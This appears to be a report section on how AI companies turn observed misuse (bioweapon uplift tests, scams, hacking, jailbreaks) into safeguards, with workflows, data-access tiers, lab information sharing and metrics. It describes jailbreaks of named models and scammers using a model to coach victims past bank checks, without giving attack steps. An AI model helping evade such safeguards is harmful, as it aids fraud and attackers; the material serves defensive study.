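Past cases may give a company little evidence about a future risk, as with biological weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic noted that chemical and biological attacks by terrorists had been rare, with limited casualties. It still made biological weapons a priority because an attack could cause a pandemic, defences are hard to build and there might be no early warning.

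Anthropic based its safeguards on tests. In one, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. That ratio was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every plan contained critical mistakes. But Anthropic used stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out the need for them from its results as a whole. It acknowledged that it is hard to estimate from such tests how much help a real attacker would get over several months.

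The company uses evidence from real misuse mainly to keep these safeguards working. It pays contractors to search the dark web for new jailbreaks and leaked access keys, and adjusts its response based on how effective and widely available a jailbreak is. But it gave lower priority to checking past traffic for jailbreaks because it hadn't found the results useful enough. Such checks could have helped it estimate how often its classifiers miss something. The 30-day retention rule it introduced four months later suggests it still saw some value in reviewing past traffic.

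Observed misuse has a more direct effect in hacking, where cases are common enough for Anthropic to learn from them without waiting for a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues point out that the company's main safety policy dropped hacking as a category in February 2026 without having set a threshold for it. Yet Guru and colleagues report that their study of banned accounts led Anthropic to expand its classifiers and probes to catch the techniques most associated with high-risk actors. The company also began developing ways to detect attacks in which AI carries out many steps by itself.

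### Should safeguards wait for real cases?

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is one argument for checking speculation about threats against real cases. Its limits on the length of answers inconvenienced honest users and did little to prevent misuse. Anthropic's first biology classifier for Fable 5 also blocked people who only wanted to understand a lab result. Experts can imagine far more threats than a company can defend against, and every safeguard has drawbacks. Asking which real actors a safeguard would stop makes those drawbacks easier to notice.

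OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues more broadly that, if AI improves gradually, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from people's use of the current one. OpenAI contrasts this with its earlier decision to withhold GPT-2, a fairly weak system, over fears of malicious use. The argument depends on smaller harms appearing before larger ones, and early enough for a company to respond.

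Relying on records of past abuse is reasonable for scams, where a provider can learn from the first hundred victims and protect later ones, but much less safe for a pandemic, where the first successful attack could be the catastrophe. According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma", in which AI abilities can advance faster than the scientific evidence about their risks. The report proposes an "if-then" commitment, in which a company decides in advance what safeguards it will add if a model reaches a certain capability.

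The first cases may also be too ambiguous to settle anything. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that researchers used the company's models to develop such weapons, but Anthropic hadn't claimed that they meant harm. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Klein calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation". If Anthropic had waited for a confirmed weapons project before building its biology safeguards, it might still not have them.

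If an attack that would cause $1 trillion of harm had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a safeguard that halved that chance would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. It would be worthwhile if it cost $100 million. Four years without an attack would be no argument against the safeguard, because the chance of four such years is 99.6% even without it.

The weakness of this argument is that someone could invent a one in 1,000 chance for almost any disaster. A company should therefore have to explain how the harm would happen, test whether its model helps with the hardest steps, and say what results would lead it to relax the safeguard, but it shouldn't have to show that someone has already been harmed. Real cases can then correct parts of the scenario, as the venom and toxin research did for Anthropic's biology classifier.

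## How can enforcement and research teams work together?

Real cases can improve a classifier or a threat model only if investigators share them in a form that researchers can use. This takes planning because the two teams need different things from the same records. An enforcement team has to act quickly, keep its methods secret and be as certain as it can about one actor. A research team wants a sample that represents all users, labels that mean the same thing from year to year, and results it can publish.

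If the enforcement team improves its fraud classifier in March, it will catch more scammers, but researchers can no longer compare March's count with February's. Investigators will want to spend their time on the accounts most likely to lead to a criminal network, while researchers would learn more about overall misuse from accounts picked at random, most of them innocent. If researchers publish the behaviour that gives scammers away, scammers can learn to avoid it. Once investigators have enough evidence for a ban, they have little reason to work out what the AI contributed, which may be what researchers most want to know.

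Some of these conflicts are easy to settle. Researchers shouldn't delay a ban to collect more data while scammers are taking people's money, and they can usually wait a few months to publish if that protects a detection method. But if urgent cases always take priority over research, the provider won't learn what abuse it is missing.

### One case from finding to fix

In the imaginary investment scam, AI let the scammers talk to more people, but their bank accounts could take only 10 payments a month before a bank noticed. Suppose an investigator now finds that they are also asking the model how victims should answer when bank staff question a transfer. The provider could handle the finding like this:

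| Step | Owner | Output | Done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Investigator | A case note, and bans on the accounts | Day 1 |
| De-identified summary | Case editor on the enforcement team | One page that researchers may read | Day 3 |
| Threat-model update | Threat-modelling researcher | A revised entry for bank checks | Day 5 |
| Test item | Evaluation researcher | 50 scam requests and 1,000 harmless ones | Day 9 |
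| Classifier change | Classifier engineer | A retrained classifier | Day 14 |
| Check for wrongful refusals | Evaluation researcher | A decision to release it or send it back | Day 20 |
| Report back | Case editor | Results and questions for the investigator | Day 21 |

The case note should separate what the investigator saw, what they inferred, and what they don't know. In this case, the investigator saw the model write answers for victims to give their banks, thinks the same people run all 30 accounts, and doesn't know whether any bank believed the answers. The case editor keeps these distinctions while removing names and bank details. The editor also records how the case was discovered and which version of the classifier was running, so that researchers can judge which similar cases the provider would miss.

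The threat-modelling researcher had assumed that AI didn't affect the bank checks. The scammers can now persuade 20 people a month to pay, so if coaching gets 15 payments past the checks instead of 10, the number of victims rises by half. One case can't show how many more payments coaching lets through, so the researcher marks the step as "seen once, effect unknown".

The evaluation researcher does not show the engineer the test requests, so the engineer trains the classifier on separate examples. The harmless test requests come from people such as house buyers who want to know what their bank will ask about a large transfer. The retrained classifier catches 46 of the 50 scam requests but also blocks 40 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so the researcher sends it back. The next version catches 43 of the scam requests and blocks three of the harmless ones.

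That may still be too many. If 100,000 honest people and 100 scammers ask such questions each month, the classifier would stop about 86 scammers and 300 honest people. The provider might show a fraud warning instead of blocking the request. The warning might also reach a victim whom a scammer has told to ask the question.

The investigator can then search stored conversations for the same behaviour and check whether the scammers have found another way to ask. The researchers' report also shows which details they used, which should help the investigator write a better case note next time.

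### Access, definitions and records of change

Not everyone in this process needs to read the conversations. The law limits access, and a provider also has a security reason to restrict it, since each extra reader could leak a detection method.

| Group | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Investigators on the case | Full conversations, account details and payment records |
| A few approved researchers | Relevant passages without identifying details |
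| Other researchers | Summaries, labels and test results |
| Outside partners and the public | Totals, general descriptions and, where they would protect someone, indicators of compromise |

The main drawback of these tiers is that most researchers can't check whether a summary is right. They should be able to ask an approved colleague to compare a claim with the original text. Approval should end when the project does, and the provider should log each time someone opens a conversation.

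The teams also need to use the same words for the same things. A record needs separate fields for the behaviour and the reason for the ban, because the two can differ. For instance, Anthropic banned the toxin researcher for evading regional restrictions. Clear definitions also help staff decide where a case belongs. For example, Anthropic has published lists of the requests that its Fable 5 hacking classifiers should and shouldn't block, and scams with no hacking element fall outside them.

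A severity label needs a date as well as a number, because its meaning can change even when its definition stays the same. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity compares what a jailbroken model can do with the other tools available at the time. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, in December 2021 could have rated as severe. It would rate zero today because every scanner can find the flaw.

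A detection log records every change that could affect how much misuse the provider finds, such as a new classifier, a different threshold, extra investigators or an outage. It would include the eleven months when Anthropic's biology filters were off for contractors. Suppose fraud cases rise from 100 to 160 in the month a new classifier starts, and the old one, still running in the background, would have led to only 104 cases. With the log, a researcher can attribute 56 of the 60 extra cases to the new classifier instead of mistaking the whole rise for an increase in fraud.

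Finally, the provider should reserve some reviewers' time for random audits, and the head of enforcement shouldn't be able to reassign that time alone. If ten reviewers each read for 30 hours a week and spend 5% of that time on audits, at three minutes per conversation, they can read 300 random conversations a week. That is about 15,600 a year, enough to track common kinds of misuse.

### What companies have disclosed

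Anthropic says its threat investigators work in its Safeguards organisation, the same part of the company as the people responsible for its defences. The study of 832 banned accounts shows how this arrangement can work. Investigators' summaries became coded data, which then guided changes to classifiers. But Guru and colleagues don't report how many more attackers the new classifiers catch, or how many security professionals they wrongly block.

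Google's threat analysts pass their findings to Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. The analysts also investigate attacks outside Gemini, so they can sometimes learn what happened after a conversation ended. In late 2025 an unidentified actor used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Soon after, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the actor target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A researcher with only the Gemini conversations could not have confirmed that the searches led to an attack.

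Outside evidence can also show that a harmless-looking request is part of an attack. Google's analysts found malware they call HONESTCUE, which requests pieces of code from Gemini while running. They judged that these requests probably wouldn't look malicious to anyone who didn't know about the malware. The finding may therefore be more useful for detecting suspicious accounts than for training Gemini to refuse them.

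Google says that DeepMind used such findings to strengthen its classifiers and the model, so that Gemini would refuse to help with these types of attack. Google doesn't publish refusal rates from before and after the changes, so the public has little evidence of how much safer the changes made the model.

Anthropic's work with Verizon let another organisation interpret Anthropic's enforcement data. Guru and colleagues emphasised that attackers were becoming more dangerous. Verizon's report, as CGTN (2026) quotes it, concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", though it warned that this might soon be out of date. The two conclusions are compatible, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's would probably be more alarmed. Verizon isn't a fully independent reviewer, because it relied on Anthropic's analysis and has early access to Anthropic's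 Mythos model for defensive work.

The effect of Anthropic's talks with MITRE about adding AI-driven behaviour to ATT&CK is less clear. MITRE added AI-related techniques in October 2026, four months after Anthropic disclosed the talks. MITRE ATT&CK names 12 outside contributors to that release and identifies none of them as working for Anthropic. Anthropic may have influenced the changes informally, or MITRE may have made them anyway.

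### Sharing between labs

A banned scammer can move to another company's model, so a finding is more useful if other companies learn about it. The main channel for the largest American developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about serious risks from advanced AI.

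The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that members can share: weaknesses in models and their safeguards, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for safety and security, including profiling threat actors, building evaluations and generating synthetic training data to fix known gaps. A member could therefore take another company's finding through most of the process described above.

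This agreement would only partly cover the investment scam. The provider could probably share how the scammers got round its safeguards, but their phone numbers and payment details don't clearly belong to any of the three categories. Another company would need details like those to recognise the scammers on its own service. As the Forum describes it, the agreement is better suited to fixing models than to catching ordinary criminals.

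The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests in biology and hacking. It says the sharing has led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no measurements or examples of attacks that members stopped. The members are in effect assessing their own project, so this is weak evidence that it works.

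In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank. These competitors have a reason to cooperate against copying because they are the victims. They have less commercial reason to pool information about scams, where most of the losses fall on other people.

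Other groups want to widen the exchange. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Nvidia, has announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center. Fusion centers usually pool intelligence from several organisations. But if each exchange defines its own categories, researchers could count the same case several times.

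### When a finding reaches the government

The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies the authorities after an event that meets set criteria. It warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty or a penalty. Its members would benefit from lighter reporting duties, but an episode in June 2026 suggests the concern is reasonable.

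Amazon researchers found a way to make Anthropic's new Fable 5 model identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended both models for everyone.

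Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had given her the report, so her assessment isn't fully independent.

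The episode did produce an unusually well-documented fix. Within 18 days of the order, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. But the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, though the company didn't say how many more. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that tested Fable, found its safeguards so broad that they interrupted security professionals' routine work.

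Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let it test new safeguards, and send it threat intelligence reports before publication. The company is also developing the jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the draft, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A shared scale could make another sudden dispute less likely. Someone independent should do the scoring, because a developer has an interest in a low score and a competitor may have an interest in a high one.

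### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders also find misuse. The security firm Gambit Security uncovered the AI-assisted attack on Mexican government agencies while testing new ways of searching for threats, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic then investigated and banned the accounts. A less prominent outsider may have trouble getting a company's attention.

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports of security flaws. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. The companies that did mention them were much readier to accept some kinds of report than others:

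| Problem | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

As with sharing between labs, cooperation seems easier when the company stands to lose something. There are also technical reasons for the exclusions. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour aren't separate flaws it can fix directly, and Google said a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Google's point holds for someone who gets a model to swear, but not for a scammer who sends the output to victims.

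The figures may understate how many reports companies accept. Piao and colleagues note that the coding company Cursor has fixed AI-related flaws even though its policy doesn't mention them. Eight companies, including OpenAI, direct people with AI-related concerns to another channel that offers no reward. Anthropic has since opened a programme for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5.

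Someone who reports misuse of an app may not know which company's model it runs on. Piao and colleagues recommend that app makers forward such reports to the model's developer or tell people where to send them. They call OpenAI's threat intelligence reports a step in the right direction, but want companies to share data so that outside researchers can study the harm themselves.

Companies need to protect these channels from criminals. One suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies it had broken into and extorted. Anthropic found that the same attacker appeared to search other people's reports for information about targets. Providers should therefore restrict access to outside reports as carefully as access to their own case files.

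### Choosing what to measure

If managers judge an enforcement team by how many accounts it bans, the team can do well by removing thousands of throwaway accounts and postponing a difficult investigation. Counting publications has similar problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside scorecard of AI companies, lists OpenAI's misuse reports by date, and one title appears twice. Even an accurate list wouldn't show whether the reports led to better safeguards.

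Research teams can also choose a flattering measure, such as the share of ATT&CK techniques that their detectors cover. A study of Windows security by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense found that detection can be weak even when coverage is high. A detector might count as covering a technique even if it recognises only one way to carry it out.

A better measure for both teams is the time from a case to a tested fix, which was 20 days for the invented scam. Security teams already use a similar measure for software flaws. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that the median time to install a fix grew by 11 days in the past year. A provider has to include the cases it hasn't fixed. If it fixes four of ten cases in 5, 7, 9 and 20 days, the median for those four is 8 days, but six cases are still open after 20 days. It should also report wrongful refusals, or teams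 could meet their target by blocking too much.

The rate at which banned actors return shows whether bans have a lasting effect. The operator of the covert platform for life scientists, for example, was back within days. But a provider can count only the returns it recognises. Suppose it bans 100 scam networks and 60 come back. If investigators recognise 30 of them, the measured return rate is 30%. If they search half as hard and recognise only 15, the measured rate falls to 15%, and bans appear more effective even though the same 60 networks came back.

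Seeded tests can help correct for returning networks that investigators miss. If investigators recognise half of the test accounts that imitate returning networks, a measured return rate of 30% suggests a true rate of about 60%, or more if real scammers are better disguised than the test accounts.
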